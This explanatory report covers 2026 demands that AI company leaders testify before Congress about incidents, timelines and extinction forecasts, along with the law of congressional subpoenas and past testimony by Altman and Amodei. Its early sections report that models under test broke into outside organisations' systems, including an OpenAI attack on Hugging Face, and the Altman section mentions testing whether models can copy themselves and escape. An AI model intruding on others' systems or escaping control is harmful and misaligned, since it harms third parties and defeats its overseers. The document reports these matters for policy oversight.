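# Calling the heads of AI companies to testify about timelines and disaster forecasts

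## Who wants AI company leaders to testify, and about what?

In the second half of 2026, members of the United States Congress and various advocacy groups began pressing for the heads of the largest AI companies to testify publicly under oath. A series of security incidents at those companies prompted the first demands, and predictions from inside the industry, some about human extinction, prompted more. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so most of what Congress knows about these systems is what the companies have chosen to disclose.

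In this debate, a *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, for example that a model will do any office job as well as a person by 2030. The level that causes the most alarm is *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds humans at almost all intellectual work. A *disaster forecast* is a stated probability, or a warning without a number, that AI will cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A short timeline doesn't imply a grim disaster forecast, since an executive might expect superintelligence within three years and think it will almost certainly be benign.

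A few companies, often called frontier AI companies, build the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI (led by Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg). Elon Musk founded another, xAI.

A hearing is a formal committee session, usually public, at which witnesses make statements and answer legislators' questions. A briefing is an informal and usually private meeting with legislators or their staff, normally without an oath or transcript. Executives often visit Washington but rarely testify. On 31 July 2026, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked Altman for a briefing in a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. Ten days later, Ramirez also signed a demand for open hearings.

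### Demands for an account of the summer's incidents

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, about the break-ins. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), 19 Democrats in all, urged Johnson to immediately schedule open hearings with the chief executives of America's largest AI companies, who "should answer questions under oath".

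They want to know what caused the incidents, what failures or possible negligence at the companies led to them, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They also want Americans to hear independent experts testify about the dangers of the technology, but they named no experts.

Casar and colleagues used executives' forecasts once in their letter, to argue for urgency. They wrote that AI chief executives have predicted that their technology could cause unemployment on a scale unseen since the Great Depression. The signatories accepted this prediction without asking which executives stand by it, what year they have in mind or what evidence they have. They also did not ask anyone for a date for superintelligence or the odds of a disaster. The "much larger catastrophe" in the letter is their own extrapolation from the incidents. A committee could grant all their requests without discussing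 forecasts, though members could still ask the executives about them.

Casar wrote to Johnson because the minority party cannot convene a hearing or issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Johnson was unlikely to agree. According to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026), he had met Altman in June, called the meeting very good and productive, and described a "light touch" approach to rules. When the letter went out, Congress had scheduled no hearing on the incidents and issued no subpoena. Casar also led letters with written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that day. On 2 September, his office called both replies insufficient in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

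Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made its demand before Casar. Its open letter of 31 July, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), called for an immediate congressional investigation of the most serious case, in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The signatories included Common Cause, Public Knowledge, climate campaigners, an association of voice actors, and computer scientists such as Moshe Vardi. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, also signed, but most of the groups do not work on extinction risk.

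J.B. Branch (2026), who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI policy, argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that OpenAI chose to build the system, set the test conditions and objectives, and deliberately left safeguards off. Branch therefore saw the incident as a foreseeable failure of private decision-making, and argued that voluntary promises cannot settle how much risk the public should bear. Branch wanted hearings as well as the incident reports and technical findings, and singled out the unexplained period after Hugging Face had repelled the intrusion and before OpenAI noticed it.

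Altman was at the Capitol that same week, meeting senators in private. In a Public Citizen statement, Branch said Altman should not be allowed to leave Washington without Congress publicly seeking an explanation from him. Branch was objecting to the privacy of the meetings, which gave lawmakers access to Altman but not the public.

### Forecasts from inside Anthropic

A resignation on 8 September shifted attention from past incidents to predictions. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced on X that he was leaving the industry, and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not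 deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks and are "locked in a race to get there first". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team and was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction,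 perhaps in the next few years. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

The three statements differ more than the headlines suggested. Coxon gave a deadline, the end of the decade, but no probability, and he was reporting what other people believe. Marks gave no number either. Only Hubinger gave an outcome, a probability and a time limit, and his limit is around 2036, not 2030. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) cautions that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at effectively zero. Still, Hubinger's figure is not an outlier. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and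 10% when the question specified loss of human control.

None of the three runs a company. If Marks's remark about seniority is true, the people at the top are at least as worried as Hubinger, and a committee could ask Amodei directly whether they are.

Calls for hearings came within a day. "This is an emergency," Casar wrote in a post reported by the progressive news site Common Dreams. He said Congress "must convene hearings" and pass a ban on superintelligence that he was sponsoring with Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. Others complained that Congress had done little. The journalist Eric Michael Garcia wrote that there had been "almost zero hearings" on the dangers of AI. Paul Williams, who runs the think tank Center for Public Enterprise, pointed out that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months.

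Most members who reacted, though, wanted legislation rather than testimony. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, wanted urgent action. Proposals ranged from a mandatory "kill switch" to a special session of Congress, which the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna called for. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader John Thune were already drafting a bipartisan safety bill, while Sanders planned to bring in experts for a briefing, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A week later, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the autumn recess because they wanted votes on AI safeguards, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026).

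The senior Democrat on one congressional committee was not persuaded by the forecasts. Speaking anonymously, the lawmaker told Solender of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. An executive who gave a high probability of disaster under oath could meet the same response.

Hearings also appealed tactically because they commit a party to less than a bill does. According to a Washington Sun report relayed in Mesa's *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, built a program to track colleagues' posts. In September, the program generated a memo that recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". Jeffries's office said he did not know about the program and never used its material.

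One hearing did come about, at the New York City Council. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported on 5 October that Coxon would testify there that day, alongside representatives of some of the biggest AI companies. The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear while the city considered its own package of AI safeguards.

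### Explaining, forecasting and justifying

These appeals combine demands that executives explain an incident, forecast the future, and justify continuing to build AI. Each demand needs a different kind of answer.

When an executive explains a past incident, committee staff can check the account against logs and internal messages. That is why Casar and Branch both asked for records as well as witnesses.

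An executive who names a year for superintelligence, or a probability of disaster, is reporting a belief that no record can verify. Nobody can score the forecast until the outcome is known, but a committee can at least find out whether the executive has told staff or investors something different.

A company's justification for continuing to build depends partly on forecasts, which are needed to weigh the danger. It also depends on whether competitors would carry on if the company stopped, and on who is entitled to take such a risk on behalf of everyone else. Marks cited the industry's usual reasons, which are commercial incentives and the fear of less responsible rivals. Coxon rejected them, arguing in part, according to The Next Web, that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

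Sanders came closest to demanding a justification. On the day of Casar's letter, Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg and told them to pause AI development, citing their companies' published promises. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outpaced its safety procedures. Meta and OpenAI had each written in 2025 that they would halt development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk or capability without adequate safeguards. "That moment is here," Sanders wrote. He did not request testimony or a forecast, but he warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not.

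Quoting a company's promises back to its chief executive is a good way to get a reasoned answer, but Sanders's version has weak points. He asserted that AI had reached the critical threshold without applying any company's own test for it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had abandoned a unilateral commitment in its scaling policy in February, so Amodei could reply that the 2023 wording no longer bound the company, though he would then have to explain why. Sanders also described a petition by AI company employees as a call for "a pause button". *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the petition did not call for a pause but asked governments to keep open the option of buying time.

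Sorted by what they ask for, the main calls look like this:

| Who asked | Date (2026) | What they asked for | Nature of the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogles and Ramirez, via House Homeland Security Committee Democrats | 31 July | A briefing from OpenAI | Explain an incident |
| Public Citizen and its coalition | 31 July | A congressional investigation | Explain an incident |
| Casar and colleagues | 10 August | Open hearings with chief executives under oath, and independent experts | Explain the incidents and discuss regulation |
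| Sanders | 10 August | A pause in AI development | Justify continuing, by implication |
| Casar, as quoted by Common Dreams | September | Hearings and a ban on superintelligence | A response to disaster forecasts, with no questions specified |

None of the formal requests in the table is for a timeline or a probability from a chief executive. The idea that Congress should make them give one comes from the reaction to Coxon and remains informal.

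### What the next Congress plans to investigate

In September, many Democrats were already describing AI as work for 2027. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that it should be among the top priorities of the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the 3 November midterms, and from 3 January 2027 they will hold the committee chairs and the power to subpoena. They will also have public support. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans said they do not trust the leaders of AI companies.

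So far, the firmest plans for investigations concern subjects other than AI. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) listed the Epstein files, Elon Musk, the Iran war and President Trump's business interests as likely subjects. Musk controls a frontier AI company, but the story is about investigations of Trump.

The technology executive under the most pressure is Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes a running list of lawmakers' statements. Its entries for 23 November concern Nvidia's decision to reinstate Huang as chief executive. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey wants Huang and two cabinet secretaries to testify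 under oath before the Senate Banking Committee. Three House committees, still under Republican chairs, had already scheduled a transcribed interview with Huang for 1 December, which means he would be questioned in private with a full written record. The sworn testimony sought from Huang concerns compliance with export controls on chips, not when superintelligence might arrive.

The summer's incidents remain the clearest declared subject for testimony from the companies that build the models. The 29 House members who signed Rep. Greg Casar's August letter to OpenAI, published by his office, wrote that Congress must hold oversight hearings and fully investigate both the incident and OpenAI's culpability. They wrote as members of the minority, but from January their party will decide which hearings take place.

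A new committee may take on the work. In September Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, a temporary panel for a single subject, and Representative Ted Lieu of California privately proposed the same idea to House leaders. Some members disliked it because it might overlap with existing committees' jurisdictions. The proposal was still under consideration in November, when Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* for a committee of both chambers concerned with automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. Of all the plans, this one comes closest to addressing timelines,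 because a committee studying automated AI research would almost certainly have to ask the companies how soon they expect it.

In September, Jeffries, now the Democrats' nominee for Speaker, had not decided on a select committee. His office's most recent statement on oversight, *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Statement Announcing House Democratic Task Force* (3 December 2026), announces a task force on corruption, accountability and litigation, led by Joe Neguse of Colorado. The task force will coordinate investigations with the incoming committee chairs. The statement does not mention AI companies.

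## Can a legislature force an executive to appear and answer?

Congress can legally compel almost anyone in the United States, including the head of a private company, to appear before a committee, but making an unwilling witness talk is much harder. A committee can issue a subpoena within days, but punishing someone who ignores it usually takes a vote of the full House or Senate, and then the help of prosecutors or judges. Most witnesses agree on terms with the committee before any of this is needed.

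### From invitation to subpoena

A committee normally begins by inviting the witness. Its staff and the company's lawyers then negotiate over the date, the subjects, any documents and whether the session will be public. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, calls informal and voluntary methods like these the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations.

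In mid-November 2026, Republicans were negotiating for Jensen Huang of Nvidia to appear before Congress, according to CBS News' *GOP lawmakers push Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to appear before Congress* (2026). *‘The American people need answers’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 17 November Huang had agreed to the House interview. The questioning on 1 December lasted more than 11 hours. On 3 December Huang testified under oath before the Senate Banking Committee, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The Banking Committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to use only if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

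When negotiation fails, the committee issues the subpoena and has it served, or delivered to the witness. A company's lawyers usually accept it on the executive's behalf, but in 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee turned to US marshals after Discord and X refused to accept subpoenas for their executives. The witness can still object in writing, and the chair can narrow the demand or postpone the date.

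A witness generally cannot ask a court to cancel the subpoena in advance. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's protection for legislators' "Speech or Debate" stops judges from interfering at that stage. An executive who thinks a subpoena is unlawful has to refuse to comply, risk contempt, and raise the objection as a defence. But if a committee demands a company's records from someone else, such as its bank, the company can sue the record holder to block disclosure, because it has no chance to refuse for itself.

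### Who can issue one

The Speaker of the House has no authority to subpoena people to a hearing, but committees do, as Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath* reported. The Next Web's headline about Casar's August request for hearings, "Only Mike Johnson can make it happen," reflects a common misunderstanding of the Speaker's role. The Speaker's power is indirect. Committee chairs belong to the Speaker's party and want its leaders' support, and the Speaker largely controls when the House votes on contempt.

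In most House committees, the chair can issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Senate chairs have less freedom. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair act without the ranking member's consent. The full committee's chair gained that power only in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Congress’ Subpoena and Oversight Changes Merit Businesses’ Review* (2025) reported that the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles technology, was considering the same change, but Commerce was not among the exceptions the Congressional Research Service found in 2026.

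A ranking member who objects can delay a Senate chair's subpoena, but usually can't block it if the chair has enough votes on the committee. Most committees in both chambers also allow a majority of members to authorise a subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*. These are all the outgoing Congress's rules, and the new Congress can change them in January.

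The minority has much weaker tools. Its members can write letters, publish staff reports and hold unofficial hearings. House Rule XI also entitles them to call their own witnesses for at least one day of an official hearing, if most of the committee's minority members ask the chair before the hearing ends. That right applies only if the majority has opened a hearing on the subject, and it doesn't include a subpoena, so it would not have compelled Altman to testify in August.

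Minority members can also move during a committee meeting to subpoena someone, which forces the majority to vote. In February 2025, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee blocked a Democratic motion to subpoena Elon Musk by 20 votes to 19. A similar motion succeeded that July, when three Republicans on one of the committee's subcommittees joined Democrats in demanding the Justice Department's Epstein files. Republicans will depend on these tools from January.

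### Can a committee ask for a probability of extinction?

The Constitution does not mention a power to investigate, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress has one. The Senate was investigating why the Attorney General had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome scandal, and it wanted testimony from his brother, a private citizen. A lower court sided with the brother because it thought the Senate was really putting the Attorney General on trial. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that the power to inquire, and to enforce the inquiry, is part of the power to make laws. It presumed that the Senate wanted information to help it legislate.

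A subpoena must serve a valid legislative purpose, but courts interpret this requirement broadly. The subject must be one on which Congress could pass a law, though the committee need not have a bill in mind. In *Eastland*, the Court said that a valid inquiry needs "no predictable end result". Judges also decline to examine members' motives. But a committee may not investigate simply to punish someone, or conduct what amounts to a criminal trial.

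*Watkins v. United States* (1957) gave witnesses a way to challenge irrelevant questions. John Watkins, a labour organiser, had answered a House committee's questions about himself but refused to say whether certain other people had been Communists. The Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had never made clear what it was investigating or how the questions related to it. It also warned Congress not to "expose for the sake of exposure". As a result, when a witness objects that a question is irrelevant, the committee must state the subject of its inquiry and explain how the question is pertinent to it. The subject must also fall within the jurisdiction the House or Senate has given the committee.

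Asking an executive "What is your probability of human extinction from AI?" would very probably pass the legislative purpose test, because members of Congress voting on the superintelligence ban that Casar and Sanders propose would want to know how dangerous the people building the technology think it is. The question would probably be lawful even without their bill, since Congress could legislate on the subject at any time.

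Pertinence depends more on how the committee prepares. Huang's Senate hearing was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A witness there could reasonably have objected that a question about extinction was not pertinent. If a chair opens a hearing by saying that its subject is the risk from superintelligence and the bill to ban it, the committee can easily answer that objection.

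An executive might instead invoke the First Amendment, arguing that the government cannot force people to state their opinions. The leading cases concerned facts and records, so a demand for a personal forecast would be somewhat new. But no witness has yet persuaded the Supreme Court to throw out a subpoena from Congress, or a conviction for contempt, on First Amendment grounds. In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), it said judges must weigh the witness's interests against Congress's need for the information.

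The argument can work better on politicians than on judges. In 1971 a House committee voted 25 to 13 to recommend contempt against Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, who had refused to hand over unbroadcast footage from a documentary. Several members feared that punishing Stanton would intimidate the press, and the full House sent the matter back to committee.

An executive may not give a number even when the question is lawful. Contempt law punishes a refusal to answer, and "I don't know" or "I don't think anyone can put a figure on it" counts as an answer.

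### What a witness can withhold

The Fifth Amendment lets a witness refuse to give testimony that they reasonably believe prosecutors could use against them, either directly or as a lead to other evidence. Innocent people can invoke it too. An executive asked about the summer's break-ins could have grounds to do so, because the break-ins may raise questions of criminal liability. Giving an estimate of the probability of extinction seems less likely to incriminate anyone, unless it contradicted what the company had told investors.

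The privilege against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, so a company cannot invoke it. It usually does not protect the contents of existing business documents, although the act of handing them over can sometimes incriminate a person by confirming that the documents exist and are genuine.

A committee can override the privilege by granting immunity. Two-thirds of the committee, or a majority of the full chamber, must vote to ask a court for an order compelling the testimony. The Attorney General gets ten days' notice and can delay the order by another 20 days, but cannot veto it. Prosecutors then cannot use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against the witness, except in a case for perjury or contempt. This is a serious drawback if the Justice Department may want to bring charges over the same incident.

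Attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, is less certain to protect a witness. Judges developed it for the courts, and both chambers of Congress have long maintained that it doesn't bind them. Committees often respect it anyway, after weighing their need for the information against the harm to the witness. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), however, the Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas "have long been understood to retain common law and constitutional privileges". Some lawyers take this to mean that Congress must honour the privilege. The Congressional Research Service doubts it, noting that the remark was not part of the binding decision and may only describe what committees choose to do.

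Trade secrets have no constitutional privilege of their own either, so on Congress's reasoning a committee can demand them. In *FTC v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1980), a federal appeals court similarly refused to keep companies' confidential records, held by a federal agency, from congressional committees. It presumed that the committees would handle the records responsibly. An AI company could fairly object that its internal timeline reveals the results of unreleased models. A sensible compromise is to hear that part in closed session, because a House committee normally has to vote before anyone can release such testimony.

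### With and without an oath

Lying to Congress can be a crime even if the witness has not sworn an oath, but perjury under 18 U.S.C. 1621 requires one. The witness must also wilfully say something false about a matter material to the inquiry while enough committee members are in the room. House committees need at least two members present, and most Senate committees need only one. A false statement in a sworn deposition taken by staff can also be perjury if the committee has the authority to hold depositions.

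Another law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly make false statements in "any investigation or review" that a committee conducts. It does not require an oath, which matters because most statements to committees are unsworn. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, the same as for perjury, and a fine of $250,000. The law applies to voluntary testimony and apparently to interviews with committee staff.

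The federal false-statements law probably does not cover an executive's private conversations with individual members. Neither Altman's July meetings with senators nor Casar's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic were committee investigations. The legal risk therefore rises most when a committee formally takes up the matter, and an oath adds comparatively little. Under either the false-statements law or the perjury law, prosecutors would have to show that the witness knew the statement was false, which would be difficult with a forecast.

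Many committees let the chair decide whether witnesses testify under oath, so members who want sworn testimony should settle this before the hearing.

### How Congress enforces a subpoena

If a witness refuses to appear or answer, Congress can respond with criminal contempt, a civil suit or its own power of arrest. *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2017) explains that contempt can be used to punish a witness or to secure compliance, and that some of these routes are better for one purpose than the other.

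*Criminal contempt* is mainly a punishment, and a conviction does not oblige the witness to testify afterwards. Under 2 U.S.C. 192, wilfully defying a subpoena is a misdemeanour that can bring a fine and up to a year in prison. The committee reports the refusal, the full chamber normally votes, and its presiding officer sends the case to a US attorney, a federal prosecutor who answers to the Justice Department. The statute makes it the prosecutor's "duty" to bring the case before a grand jury, but administrations of both parties have insisted that they may decline. The threat of contempt can still bring compliance. During a 1990s investigation of the White House Travel Office, officials handed over disputed documents on the day the House was due to vote on contempt.

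A *civil suit* is a better way to get answers. The committee asks a federal judge to order the witness to comply, and a witness who still refuses is in contempt of court. A statute expressly lets the Senate bring such suits against private witnesses once the full Senate authorises them.

The House has no equivalent statute. Under its rules, only the House can authorise or direct enforcement, according to Gibson Dunn's *Table of Authorities of House and Senate Committees* (2023), though the House has let a group of party leaders, the Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group, authorise suits without a floor vote. When the House sued Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, an appeals panel ruled in 2020 that the House had no right to sue, partly because Congress had granted that right only to the Senate. The full court vacated the ruling after the parties settled, which left the question open. A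 company executive could raise it again but, unlike McGahn, would have no claim to executive privilege.

*Inherent contempt* lets the House or Senate act against a witness without a prosecutor or a lawsuit. The chamber orders its Sergeant at Arms to arrest the witness, holds its own hearing, and can detain the person until they comply or that Congress ends. Neither chamber appears to have used this power since the 1930s, and critics consider it slow and unseemly. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* confirms that Congress retains it, "subject to practical limitations". Senator Sam Ervin's threat to use it during Watergate helped make President Nixon's aides testify.

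### If an AI executive ignores a subpoena in February 2027

Suppose a House committee chair subpoenas the chief executive of a frontier AI company for a hearing on superintelligence in late February 2027, and the executive does not come. The chair would reject the executive's objections and ask the committee to vote for contempt. The Democratic majority could then pass a contempt resolution in the full House without Republican votes.

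Past cases give a rough idea of what might follow:

| Step | Who decides | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt vote | The committee, then the full House | Steve Bannon, an adviser to Donald Trump: four weeks from subpoena to House vote (2021) |
| Decision to prosecute | The Justice Department | Bannon: indicted 22 days after the vote. Merrick Garland, Attorney General: declined after two days (2024). Lois Lerner, a former tax official: declined after almost 11 months (2015) |
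| Punishment | A jury, then trial and appeal judges | Bannon: entered prison two years and eight months after the vote |
| House civil suit | House leaders or the full House, then judges | McGahn: just over two years from subpoena to interview (2019–2021) |
| Senate civil suit | The full Senate, then judges | Carl Ferrer, a technology executive: under five months from Senate vote to court order (2016) |
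| Arrest by the House | The full House | No recent case |

If the House moved as fast as it did against Bannon, it could vote on contempt in March. Trump's Justice Department would then decide whether to prosecute, since Trump remains president until January 2029. Its prosecutors would be reluctant to help a majority that, NPR reported, plans to investigate him.

Whether a contempt citation leads to prosecution might also depend on which executive refused to testify. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang testified that Trump called twice during Huang's brief absence as Nvidia's chief executive. An administration that close to a company's leader might well decline to prosecute, while an executive who had fallen out with the White House could face charges within weeks.

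Even if prosecutors initially did nothing, the next administration could still charge the executive until February 2032, because federal law generally allows five years to bring charges.

A House committee that wanted answers more than punishment would sue, but delay would favor the executive. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, and the next Congress ends on 3 January 2029. A case that took as long as McGahn's would still be unresolved in March 2029. The new House, which might have a different majority, would have to reissue the subpoena.

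A Senate committee would have a clearer right to sue and probably a quicker case. The closest precedent is the case against Ferrer, who ran the classified advertising site Backpage and failed to appear at a Senate hearing in November 2015. The Senate authorised a suit the following March, and in August a judge rejected Ferrer's First Amendment arguments and ordered him to produce documents. He appeared in January 2017, 14 months late, and invoked the Fifth Amendment. The Senate has since approved a civil action against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital company, according to the Congressional Research Service.

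Delays like these give both sides good reason to settle. McGahn's case ended with a transcribed interview behind closed doors, and an AI executive's lawyers could offer the same in the first week. The committee would get its answers in weeks instead of years, and lying would still be a crime under section 1001. But the public would not see the executive answer, and Casar had asked for open testimony.

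## What have AI company leaders told Congress about timelines and disaster?

In open testimony so far, AI companies have told Congress more about when they expect powerful AI than about how dangerous they think it will be. Over four hearings between May 2023 and June 2025, their timelines grew more specific, but their warnings of disaster did not. Several of the most informative statements were in written testimony or in answers to questions about other topics.

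### Altman's worst fear, May 2023

Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The subcommittee's chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, swore in all three witnesses, as the committee customarily does. The other two were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience known for criticising the AI of the time.

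Blumenthal came close to asking Altman for a disaster forecast, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He reminded Altman that he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

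Altman talked about jobs and didn't mention the threat to humanity's existence. He expected a significant impact on jobs but said it was very difficult to predict. He called GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, "a tool, not a creature", and said he was very optimistic about how great future jobs would be.

After giving his own view on employment, Marcus told Blumenthal that he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear, that Altman had never said what was, and that it was "germane to find out". Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said he feared that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways. He added, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

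In that answer, Altman gave a warning without saying what might happen, when, or how likely it was. Blumenthal thanked him, and the questioning passed to Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, who asked about elections. Blumenthal had also made his question easy to avoid by asking two things at once and suggesting the less alarming answer himself. He could have asked only whether Altman still believed the remark about humanity's existence.

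Later, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone. He asked what rules they would make. Altman proposed testing whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild", among other measures. Because Kennedy had told them to assume the danger, the witnesses didn't have to say how likely it was.

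Altman was just as vague about timing. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, "may take a long time". Near the end of the hearing he said more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. He added both times that he wasn't sure, and no senator asked him for a date. Blumenthal asked Marcus how soon self-aware AI might be practical, but Marcus had no idea. Marcus thought AI capable of substantially improving itself might be two years away or 20, and had earlier suggested 50 years for AGI.

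Blumenthal said that he had also talked to Altman privately and that the greater dangers "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". Altman may have told him more privately than he did under oath.

Hawley asked Altman about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In his firmest statement about the future, Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He expected that the company would one day find something it didn't understand and really need to pause, but said "we don't see that yet". Hawley did not ask what such a finding would look like.

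### Altman's proposal for a licensing agency

Altman was much more forthcoming about regulation. In his opening statement, he suggested that the government require licences and tests for models above a certain capability level. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

When Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would check whether each model complied. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the power to revoke a licence would give companies an incentive to behave, and Altman agreed that the agency should have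 that power.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models the law should cover. Altman said the easiest test would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, with a threshold that changes as algorithms become more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or help create novel biological agents.

He told Hirono that he wanted a licensing scheme because of AGI, not because of what models could do at the time. He thought governments should treat AGI as seriously as other very powerful technologies. His proposal therefore depended on a timeline, since the country would need the agency sooner if AGI was close.

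Marcus also wanted a safety review before any widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. When Peter Welch of Vermont asked about the risks of a new agency, Altman said the agency might slow American companies so much that China made faster progress, or burden small firms with rules that only large ones could handle. Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator.

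### Amodei and two professors, July 2023

Ten weeks later, on 25 July, Blumenthal swore in Dario Amodei and two computer scientists to testify before the same subcommittee. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to keep control of machines more capable than people.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) began by asking why anyone who believed the risks were so severe would build the technology. He answered that the benefits would be profound if the risks could be managed, and that if America gave up AI, it would hand the technology to adversaries. He also argued that the best protections against powerful AI often rely on powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them. In his 2026 letter, Sanders implicitly demanded this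 kind of justification for continuing to build AI. No senator at the hearing questioned Amodei about his justification.

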